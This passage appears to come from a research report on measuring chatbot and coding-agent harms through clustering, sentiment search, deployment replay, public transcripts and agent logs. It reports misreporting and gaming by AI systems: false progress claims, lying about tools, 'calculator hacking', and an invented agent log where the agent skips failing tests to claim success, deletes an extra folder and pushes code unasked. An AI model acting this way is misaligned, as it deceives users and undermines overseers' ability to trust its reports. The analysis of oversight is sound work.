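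The boundaries between clusters are partly arbitrary, and two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. Six hundred conversations about being followed might form one cluster in the first run and three clusters of 200 in the second. The system also merges some groups that are too small to publish, so one cluster can combine unrelated activities.

Each conversation counts towards only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. If Colin asks for a pasta recipe and then about the silver car, one of the two requests will go uncounted, and it might well be the recipe. When Tamkin and colleagues checked summaries of long conversations by hand, they found that the model sometimes left out requests and typically kept the more harmful ones.

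The system's published accuracy figures measure how well it sorts conversations by topic. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, and the system assigned 94% of them to the right one. On a second set, about subjects such as drug manufacturing and extremism, it assigned 84% correctly. Most safety questions, however, are about things like the assistant's behaviour or the user's emotional state. Anthropic did not validate the system on such questions, and it warns researchers not to cite these figures to support answers to them.

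Outside researchers can test their questions on public conversations, but not on the Claude conversations they want to study. Shao and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chats from users who shared them in exchange for free chatbot access. They labelled ten conversations for each question and found that Claude's labels matched theirs 56% of the time. They then reworded the questions until the labels matched 100% of the time. This is weak evidence of accuracy because they measured the match on the same conversations they had used to revise the wording. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 26%. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual.

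The clusters can still be useful for discovery despite these problems. A false lead takes only time to check, so it is reasonable for the system to raise too many concerns, although this would make any rate calculated from them unreliable.

### Twenty-five cases in a quarter of a million

Exaggeration is less of a worry with rare harms, which may not appear at all. Suppose a harmful pattern that nobody has defined occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 cases daily, but a sample of 250,000 conversations, about the size each outside group received, would contain roughly 25.

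Suppose also that the system publishes only clusters with at least 50 conversations (an invented figure). Even if k-means puts all 25 cases in a cluster of their own, the system will drop that cluster or merge it with another. The sample could contain more than 25 cases by luck, but the chance of at least 50 is below 1 in 100,000.

The cases may well not form their own group. The conversations Shao and colleagues studied fell into 185 clusters by type of request, with an average of about 1,350 per cluster. Twenty-five cases would make up less than 2% of a cluster that size. If the model writes the description from 50 random answers, as it did in 2024, the sample will include about one of the cases on average, and none in roughly four runs out of ten. A two-sentence description of 50 answers is unlikely to mention something that appears in only one of them.

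A larger sample of 625,000 conversations would contain at least 50 cases about 95% of the time, though they would still need to land in the same group. A screener can help with the grouping. If it keeps 5% of the original sample, including all 25 cases, they will be among 12,500 conversations instead of 250,000, and could make up a quarter of a cluster of 100. But the researcher has to guess roughly where the harm is to write the screener, and a narrow guess will exclude the harms that nobody expected.

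More common harms are more likely to be detected. Sharma and colleagues found a rate of 0.076% for severe reality distortion potential. At that rate, the sample would contain about 190 cases, enough to appear in the results if most of them were grouped together.

Anthropic's safety staff could see a group of 25 because their runs have no minimum size, but outside researchers could not. Anthropic plans to raise the minimums substantially in future studies to protect privacy. Tamkin and colleagues consider the system unsuitable for rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, even without the minimums, and warn that it can't prove a pattern absent. So a harm could be affecting thousands of conversations a day even if an outside study finds no cluster of it.

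### Looking for users whose mood worsens

OpenAI has tried to find unknown problems by starting from the user's reaction. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search of past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings let the company use their data to improve its models. Reasoning models, which Sheahan calls AI judges, look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. They then consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused the change, quote the evidence and rate the severity from 0 to 7. Finally, models group similar problems and summarise them.

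Conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. In one example, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup. The mistake would have been hard to spot if the user had not come back to say that all their data was gone. In another conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and gave false progress reports for hours. In a third, it offered to continue instead of continuing, which would have been harmless once, but it did this at the end of eight messages in a row.

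Sheahan's examples each describe a single conversation, so a judge can notice a problem without seeing dozens of similar cases. The search also found known differences between models without instructions to look for them, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone compared with GPT-4o. This is a useful check, but only of whether the method can find problems people already know about. Sheahan doesn't report how many of the problems were new to OpenAI, or what share of the judges' diagnoses in ordinary traffic were correct. The test set for the judges deliberately contained more problems than ordinary traffic. GPT-5 did better on that set than the older models o3 and o1, so the method may improve as models do.

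If conversations in which mood worsens are twice as likely to contain a violation, searching only those conversations is more efficient but can still miss most violations. Suppose mood worsens in 10,000 of 100,000 conversations, and 2% of these contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. The search would cover 200 violations and leave out 900, or 82% of the total.

The missing 82% would include many cases in which the user finds the harm pleasant. Colin's mood probably improves on 19 March, when the chatbot finally agrees with him about the number plates. Sharma and colleagues' finding on thumbs-up ratings suggests that he is not unusual. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. They rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it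 again, even though it reduced their prosocial intentions (roughly, their readiness to act for others' good).

A user's mood may improve even during a harmful conversation. In a study of counselling, coaching and companionship conversations, Anthropic found that users typically became more positive as the conversation went on, and took this as a sign that Claude doesn't reinforce negative patterns. That may be right for most users, but someone whose delusion Claude had just confirmed could also become more positive, and a search for worsening mood would miss that harm.

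Many users also leave without reacting. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 WildChat conversations and found failures in 62,557 of them. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, which made the failure invisible. In 63% of all the conversations, the user sent only one message, so no later message could show a change of mood. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were still invisible. When current models answered 2,000 of the single-message requests, they failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible.

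The 79% depends on what Claude classifies as a failure, since no user confirmed the failures. OpenAI's judges also look for subtler signs than an open complaint, so they might catch some of these cases. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such signs reveal dissatisfaction. People had marked the ChatGPT replies that dissatisfied them, and the study tried to detect this dissatisfaction from the user's next message. The best methods scored about 33% on a measure where guessing scores 17.8%. The dataset had only 107 conversations, and the methods used at most one earlier message or reply, whereas a judge can read a whole conversation. Even so, the result suggests that many dissatisfied users don't make it obvious in what they type.

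Looking for signs of distress in users can also miss harms to other people, because a user who gets what they want has no reason to be upset. In one of Sheahan's examples, a possible romance scam, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card. The judge flagged it only because the message itself was full of distress, and Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch. A calmer message would probably have gone unnoticed.

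OpenAI could reduce these gaps by running the same judges on a random sample of conversations in which the user's mood stayed level or improved. In the invented example, the judges would have to read 100 conversations per violation instead of 50. The extra reading seems worthwhile to reach the other 82%, although the judges would have to recognise a problem without the user's help.

### From a lead to a count

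Suppose Insights produces a cluster of 128 conversations in which the assistant tells users that their colleagues are following them. In a sample of 250,000, that would be a rate of 0.051%. Errors in labelling and grouping affect this rate, and so does the search, since someone picked the cluster because it stood out.

If a sample contains 200 different patterns, each with a true rate of 1 in 2,500 and an expected count of about 100, the largest count will typically be around 128 by chance. A team that investigates the largest cluster and publishes its size will overstate the rate by more than a quarter. A new sample would be expected to contain about 100 cases of the same pattern.

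So the developer needs a written definition and new data. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure prevalence, and open-ended clusters to learn what each category contains. For this cluster, the fixed question might be whether the assistant presents an unsupported belief about being followed as true, to be answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable". The developer can use the original conversations to write the definition but should leave them out of the count. A definition adjusted to fit particular conversations will match them too well, just as Shao and colleagues' questions ended up matching all their test conversations. The developer then draws a random sample from a different period and checks the classifier's flags and misses as it would for any other harm.

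Once a pattern is defined, researchers can count cases that are too rare to form a cluster. If 25 conversations in a new sample of 250,000 get a "yes" and the rest get a "no", the system may suppress the "yes" category as too small, but a researcher can still get the number by subtracting the 249,975 "no" answers from the total. False alarms are a harder problem, because at a specificity of 99.9% they would outnumber the 25 real cases by about ten to one. Someone would have to read the flagged conversations to tell which are real, and outside researchers who use Insights can't read them.

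## What do full transcripts allow, and can public ones stand in for a developer's own?

A researcher who has the full text of a conversation can read it to check whether a label is correct, apply a definition written after the conversation took place, and find out how a different model would have replied. Counts and cluster summaries allow none of this. But researchers outside the developer usually have to rely on a few public collections of transcripts.

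### Reading and recoding

Reading transcripts can reveal that a label measures something other than its name suggests. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in a study for Microsoft Research, had GPT-4o-mini judge whether a chatbot had completed the user's task. They then labelled 300 WildChat conversations themselves without seeing the model's labels. Of the English conversations the model had labelled "not completed", one researcher agreed with the model on 55 of 93 and the other on only 13 of 98. Many of these conversations had no task to complete, such as one in which the user typed only "Hi". The label mostly measured whether the user had a concrete task, which the completion rate alone would not have shown, and the researchers interpreted it that way from then on.

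Developers use public text for the same purpose. Before studying about 4.5 million Claude conversations from April 2025, Anthropic ran two pilot studies on WildChat. Staff labelled some conversations by hand, then compared their labels with each other's and with the automated ones.

Recoding means applying a new definition to old conversations. Suppose Colin's chatbot company decides in June that it should have been counting confirmed delusions. It can write the definition then and calculate the rate for the week of 16 March if it still has the transcripts, but not if it kept only its counts of suicide and self-harm flags.

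*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) used existing collections in this way to study whether users check or challenge what a chatbot tells them. It labelled 489,283 pairs of an answer and the user's next message, taken from conversations that other researchers had gathered. Researchers can also use such collections to test a company's own choices. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo describes the AI Observatory, which pooled 24,521 conversations from seven earlier datasets, covering about 5,000 users and 52 models. According to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), the project found that Anthropic's filter for work-related conversations would remove 48% of the pool, and that personal and sensitive conversations were especially likely to be removed. The share in Claude's own traffic may differ, but outsiders could not have tested the filter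 with published percentages alone.

Researchers can also restore conversations that an earlier study excluded. When Potts and Sudhof counted invisible failures in WildChat, they left out conversations that the dataset's metadata marked as adversarial or explicit. Anyone who thinks those conversations matter can add them back and recount.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI's replay method, published in June 2026 as Deployment Simulation, also predicts how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues start with a random sample of user messages to the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message and delete the rest. If they drew Colin's message with the eleven number plates, they would delete the reply "There is a pattern here" and everything after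 it. The unreleased model then writes its own reply.

An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI isn't yet tracking, and the researchers add any it finds to their list. They write instructions for another model, the grader, on how to recognise each kind, and then freeze the instructions. The forecast is the share of new replies that the grader marks. After the release, the same grader applies the same instructions to the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

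Using the same grader twice makes the comparison fair, but a good match doesn't prove that either rate is correct, since the grader can make the same mistakes both times.

The study's 1.3 million conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026, with around 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The researchers used GPT-5 only as a starting point and made forecasts for the other three releases. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in retrospect. They registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, then revised them afterwards with an improved simulation, before looking at the real rates.

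Even these transcripts leave out some users and conversations. OpenAI included only users who let it use their data to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. If Colin had discussed the silver car in temporary chats, those conversations would not be in the sample.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues calculate each error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies has an error of 2 if the real rate is 5 or 20. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5. The table gives six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

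| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
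| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive because the rate more than tripled, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that. The forecasts for the two categories closest to Colin's case were less accurate. Both were slightly below GPT-5.2's rates, but the real rates were well above them.

The error on delusional beliefs could be due to chance. If that forecast came from about 200,000 conversations, the number OpenAI had sampled from GPT-5.2, it would be based on about six cases, with a 95% range of about 1 to 6.5 per 100,000. Chance is a poor explanation for the error on emotional reliance, where about 21 cases would give an upper limit of 16 per 100,000, half the real rate. That error may arise because attachment builds up over many replies, while a replay includes only one from the new model. However, simulating several turns didn't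 meaningfully improve the estimates in preliminary experiments by Williams and colleagues.

Overall, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates of misbehavior about as well as assuming they would match GPT-5.2's. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It came closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but this is of limited help because nobody knows before a release which rates will change. The simulation seems more useful as a warning of the direction of change. Across the three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least that factor in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, while OpenAI's deliberately difficult test prompts got it right in 7.

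The method's main discovery was calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 had learned to use its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. OpenAI ran its audit on simulated GPT-5.1 replies after the release and concluded that it would have found this behaviour beforehand. Calculator hacking was fairly common, and it was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period, so the result is weak evidence that the audit would catch a rare kind. The method also made its largest error on calculator hacking, predicting a rate for GPT-5.4 that was 21 times too low.

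The researchers traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They separated this cause from changes in what users ask by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This kept the messages the same, but the rates still differed from the real ones. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. A transcript is therefore not always enough for a replay, because the model's behaviour can also depend on its tools.

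This problem is worse for agents that edit files and run programs. For about 120,000 records of coding agents used by OpenAI staff, the researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original record, a copy of the code from that time and examples of earlier tool responses, among other things. When a separate model compared real and simulated continuations, it picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the simulating model had none of these materials, the figure was 11.6%.

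### Where public transcripts come from

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, collected WildChat by running two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where people share machine-learning models. Visitors had to accept pop-ups, one of which said that their data might be published. The first version contains about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024, and a later one, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests, as WildChat's creators do, that the users are more technically literate than average. The dataset also lacks anyone who would not agree to publication, which probably rules out people like Colin, who believes that his colleagues are having him followed.

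LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, recorded on a website that hosted Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models, and a demo of one model, Vicuna. Many users were presumably there to try models out, so the dataset probably includes few people who rely on one commercial chatbot every day. The collection also leans towards open-source models, according to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

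Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built the dataset in *SHARECHAT* by searching the Internet Archive for links that people had created to share a conversation publicly. It contains 142,808 conversations from five chatbots, 72% of them from ChatGPT and under 1% from Claude. These users did not know at the time that researchers would read their conversations, so the research could not have affected their behaviour. But people seldom publish a conversation that embarrasses them. Colin might well publish the conversation from the evening when the chatbot agreed with him, but not the earlier ones in which it called the silver car a coincidence. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat.

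Data donation avoids this kind of picking if people hand over their whole history. European law gives people the right to a copy of their personal data, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used this right to build a dataset called InVivoGPT. Participants requested their ChatGPT history, donated it and answered a survey. Their conversations averaged 6.0 turns and lasted 16.6 hours on average, compared with 1.7 turns and 0.2 hours in WildChat-4.8M. The longer durations suggest that some people return to the same conversation over days.

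The donors came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and said they used ChatGPT regularly. Of 80 donors analysed in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), 62.5% were from Europe and 33.75% from the United States. A separate project used a similar service, Clickworker, to recruit donors in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that 1,252 of them gave 202,590 conversations, going back to the day they first used ChatGPT. The researchers paid them more than the local minimum wage, according to *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026).

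These collections leave out people who don't do paid online tasks, people who wouldn't give strangers their chat history at any price, and presumably any chats that donors had deleted. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Red Teaming* acknowledges that donors are an unusual sample and that nobody can directly measure how unusual. It also points out the advantage that researchers can ask donors who they are and what they believe.

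Some donation projects let people choose which conversations to give, so they have the same problem as ShareChat. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 such transcripts from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. It kept only 145 after removing very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity.

### Comparing WildChat with private traffic

Only a developer can check a public collection against its own traffic. OpenAI did this by repeating its simulation with 100,000 random conversations from the first version of WildChat. The average error for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat result is surprisingly good, given that people had typed those messages to much weaker models two or three years earlier.

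Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories, and found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. So if a replay on WildChat gives 10 cases per 100,000, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 110. Such estimates are precise enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, since the rates in the study differed by up to a factor of 10,000. A regulator could not use them to determine whether a safeguard has halved a harm.

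The predictions could have looked good just because some failures are common in every model. Sheahan and Carroll therefore ranked the five models within each category, once by WildChat rates and once by real rates. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.57, so the replays also captured some differences between models. When Williams and colleagues compared models two at a time, WildChat correctly predicted which would do better 63.9% of the time, somewhat above the 50% expected by chance.

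Predictions were much worse for the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. WildChat contains little agentic use, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. In 3% of the sample, the user only greeted the chatbot. However, the replays reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one.

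Outsiders can also use WildChat to compare companies, which don't share private traffic with each other. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 conversations with 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to look for misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models also tested with Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, the ranking was almost identical to Petri's, with a correlation of 0.97. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may favour other OpenAI models. They repeated the grading with o3 and got nearly the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and may share that bias.

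Hicke and Tomlinson were much less positive about WildChat. They compared WildChat-4.8M with 2024 conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The Copilot data included conversations from about 12,000 randomly sampled users, whom they grouped by number of active days. The table shows the share of conversations on four subjects among users active on ten days or fewer.

| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat-4.8M |
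|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |

WildChat's mix of subjects and purposes most resembled that of Copilot's heaviest users. On Copilot, the more days people were active, the more messages they sent per conversation and the more complex those messages were. In WildChat, people active on more than one day differed in this way from those active on a single day, but there was no further increase with additional days. One reason may be that WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled internet address, which several people can share and which can change for the same person.

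Much of the later data appears to come from programs rather than people chatting. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of WildChat-4.8M conversations begin with one of a set of long, repeated templates. One template, which sets up a chatbot for a gaming group, appears 200,698 times. Most of the common templates surge after September 2024, so the researchers left out everything after that date.

Part of the contrast must come from Copilot itself, which was attached to a search engine. At the start of the study, its users were looking up a simple fact in 62% of conversations. ChatGPT's traffic may resemble WildChat's more than Copilot's does. But the difference in creative writing is so large that it is hard to treat WildChat as a typical sample of chatbot users.

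The third piece of evidence is that some questions from the outside research groups worked on WildChat but not on Claude's traffic. Anthropic's researchers avoid this problem by revising their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't do the same because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

### Do these findings conflict?

They mostly don't, because each project used WildChat for a different purpose. OpenAI studied how a model responds, Microsoft's researchers studied what users do, and Anthropic's partners tested whether a question would sort conversations correctly.

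Suppose conversations fall into several kinds, such as programming and travel. Let w be the share of conversations of each kind, and m the rate at which the model misbehaves in that kind. The overall rate is then

rate = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ + …

A replay uses the new model, so it can estimate each m even if the original replies came from GPT-3.5. The shares w come from the collection, and Hicke and Tomlinson's results suggest that WildChat's shares are far from typical. How much this matters depends on how much m varies between kinds.

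Suppose a model presents made-up facts as true in 0.3% of programming conversations and 0.2% of all others. With WildChat's 14.5% share of programming, the overall rate is 0.145 × 0.3% + 0.855 × 0.2%, or 0.21%. With Copilot's 5.1% share, it is also 0.21% after rounding. Now suppose the model invents visa rules in 1% of travel conversations and never in others. The overall rate is 0.006% with WildChat's share of travel and 0.032% with Copilot's, a difference of more than a factor of five. (The misbehaviour rates are invented, but the shares are those in the table.)

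So WildChat can be useful for studying failures that occur across many subjects, but unreliable for failures confined to a subject it under-represents. For a question about users, such as how many ask about travel, the answer is w itself, so it contains the full error in w. This would explain how OpenAI and Microsoft's researchers could both be right.

Anthropic's problem is with the labels. A question might produce correct labels for short stories but wrong ones for a long exchange about a contract, so its error rates can change when the mix of conversations changes. OpenAI had less of this problem because it reused graders it had already validated for its own safety reports. An outsider who writes a new classifier and tests it only on WildChat should expect its specificity to differ on a developer's traffic.

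The formula also suggests a partial remedy. If a developer published each subject's share of its traffic, outsiders could replay WildChat conversations on each subject and weight the results by those shares. In the visa example, 100,000 WildChat conversations would include about 600 on travel, with about six invented rules. Multiplying that 1% error rate by travel's 3.2% share of the developer's traffic would give the correct overall rate, though six cases allow only a rough estimate. Anyone using WildChat-4.8M would also need to remove the templates first, or near-identical prompts would make up a large part of the replay.

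Reweighting can't help with conversations that a collection doesn't contain. Replaying short exchanges from WildChat can't show how a model would answer Colin in the fifth week, when he has a long history of confirmed suspicions and has connected the assistant to his mail. Donated histories are more promising because they include long conversations and can link many from the same person. Amani and colleagues have 171,264 conversations from 613 users of four chatbots, with records of the assistants' web searches. When they sent 1,000 of these users' opening messages to one model from each company, GPT-5.3 searched the web for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. But they replayed only the opening messages, and they can't release the donated conversations, so others can't replay the rest.

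## What do records of an agent's actions add to its conversations?

The conversation with an agent contains the agent's account of its work, and the log records the work itself. Suppose Nadia, who maintains the claims software at Colin's insurance company, asks a coding agent to free up disk space and get the tests passing. Two and a half minutes later it replies that it has removed the old build files and that all tests pass. An invented log of the session might look like this:

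| Time | Event in the log | In the chat? |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:00 | User message | Yes |
| 14:02:09 | Tool call: list folder sizes. Success | No |
| 14:02:20 | Permission request: delete folders "build" and "exports_old" | No |
| 14:02:22 | User approves | No |
| 14:02:23 | Deletion. Success | Only "build" |
| 14:02:40 | Tool call: run tests. Error: 3 of 212 fail | No |
| 14:03:30 | Tool call: edit test settings. Standing rule approves. Success | No |
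| 14:03:41 | Tool call: run tests. Success: 209 pass, 3 skipped | As "all tests pass" |
| 14:03:55 | Tool call: send code to the shared repository | No |
| 14:03:56 | User interrupts | No |
| 14:04:10 | User message: "Don't share it yet" | Yes |
| 14:04:31 | Agent replies and finishes | Yes |

Only the log shows that the agent deleted a second folder, that it got the tests to pass by skipping the ones that failed, and that Nadia approved the deletion within two seconds. Neither the log nor the conversation shows whether "exports_old" held the only copy of anything, or whether Nadia read its name before she approved.

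A log can also contain much less than this. According to *TraceLab* (2026), a collection of logs from Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the raw files include the user's messages, the agent's reasoning, and the full input and output of every tool. But *AgentLogs* (2026) notes that TraceLab's creators removed the prompts, tool inputs and agent output before releasing the data. In a log stripped this way, Nadia's deletion would appear as "shell command, success", the same as the listing of folder sizes. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had installed a logging tool, shell commands made up more than 45% of the agents' 2 million tool calls. Even the metadata left in a stripped log can leak sensitive topics.

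Full logs are especially useful for checking what an agent says about its own work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. In 22.6% of the 16,118 episodes found, the agent had misreported the status of its work, often by announcing success too early. This method would count the skipped tests only if Nadia noticed and complained. Automatically comparing the agent's claims with the test output could catch them whether or not she noticed.

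### An approval is not a review

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

The same article describes a more worrying experiment. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Nadia, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing prompts with an automated check. But real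 developers would have to refuse such commands about four times as often as the testers did to stop even half of them. A logged approval is therefore poor evidence that anyone judged the action.

The 97% also leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and about half of active command-line users have written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. To measure oversight, an analyst needs to know whether a person, a rule or a classifier approved each action.

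### Errors per action, session, hour or user

Suppose the maker of Nadia's agent compares the number of wrongful deletions in 1,000 sessions from January and 1,000 from June, with each set coming from 500 users.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per session | 20 | 100 |
| Autonomous work per session | 6 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Wrongful deletions | 100 | 200 |
| Per 1,000 actions | 5 | 2 |
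| Per hour of autonomous work | 1 | 0.5 |
| Per 100 sessions | 10 | 20 |
| Per 100 users | 20 | 40 |

From January to June, the error rate per action fell by 60%, but the expected number of errors per session doubled. Multiplying the number of actions in a session by the error rate per action gives 0.1 expected errors in January (20 × 0.005) and 0.2 in June (100 × 0.002). Because sessions became five times as long, the error rate per action would have had to fall by 80% to keep the expected number of errors per session the same.

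A developer comparing two models' reliability would want the error rate per action, and someone deciding whether to give an agent a task would want the rate per session. But harmless actions dilute the rate per action. An agent that reads ten extra files before each deletion will have a lower error rate per action even if it wrongly deletes just as much. Dividing wrongful deletions by all deletions avoids this.

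Hours are harder to define. If Nadia runs three agents at once for 20 minutes, they do an hour of autonomous work in 20 minutes of her day. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that its measurements of time spent on tasks were unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

Estimating how many people an error reaches requires a count of users. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, analysed a sample of GitHub Copilot traffic from June 2026. The sample had 3.2 million users, 13 million sessions and 761 million calls to a language model, or about 59 calls per session. Nearly all of these calls were paired with a tool call. If one call in 10,000 led to a serious error (an invented rate) and no session or user had more than one, the errors would affect one session in 170 and one user in 42.

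Sessions in *TraceLab* had 101 tool calls on average, but some had eight or fewer and others more than 1,400. A rate per session is therefore easier to interpret if the developer reports it separately for short and long sessions.

In Tang and colleagues' data, the difference between code editors and the command line depends heavily on whether episodes are counted per message or per session. Developers who worked with an agent inside a code editor had 0.132 episodes per user message, 2.6 times the rate of 0.051 for those who used one from the command line. But command-line sessions contain more messages. The study's published percentages imply about 0.85 episodes per editor session and 0.68 per command-line session, which is a ratio of 1.25.

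A rate's denominator can also be a selected group of sessions. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and had a model rate the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where a classifier checks each action. These rates don't measure the risk in an ordinary session, and the article doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each mode. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, sessions flagged and found to have such harm would be 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse.

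### Are people supervising agents less?

In its February study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, and this barely changed. The threshold for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from about 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January. It then fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, so the trend may partly reflect who was using the product.

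Newer users let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed about 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic concluded that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but people also interrupt for reasons other than correcting Claude, and a log without text would record every interruption as the same event. When Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% were because the user had enough help to continue alone.

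A long run without human input isn't necessarily a sign of neglect either. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, but Baumann and colleagues found the reverse in data from outside Anthropic. Claude Code asked in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. The developers they studied are early adopters of a particular logging tool, which may explain some of the difference. Baumann and colleagues also appear to have counted only uses of a tool for asking questions, which would miss questions Claude asked in ordinary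 replies.

Anthropic's data from its public interface cover more kinds of agents but in less depth. Claude rated 998,481 tool calls and judged that 73% had some human involvement and 0.8% were irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks, at 67% of calls compared with 87% for the simplest ones. The 0.8% figure amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample, which would average 0.8 per session if each session had 100 calls. Anthropic can't tell whether these actions are spread out or concentrated in a few deployments, because it can't reliably link the calls into sessions.

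Product changes can distort trends in these records. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Manual approvals per session should have dropped from that date even if users trusted the agent no more than before. An analyst comparing July with September would need to separate users who chose auto mode from those who kept the new default.

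### METR's study of Claude Code

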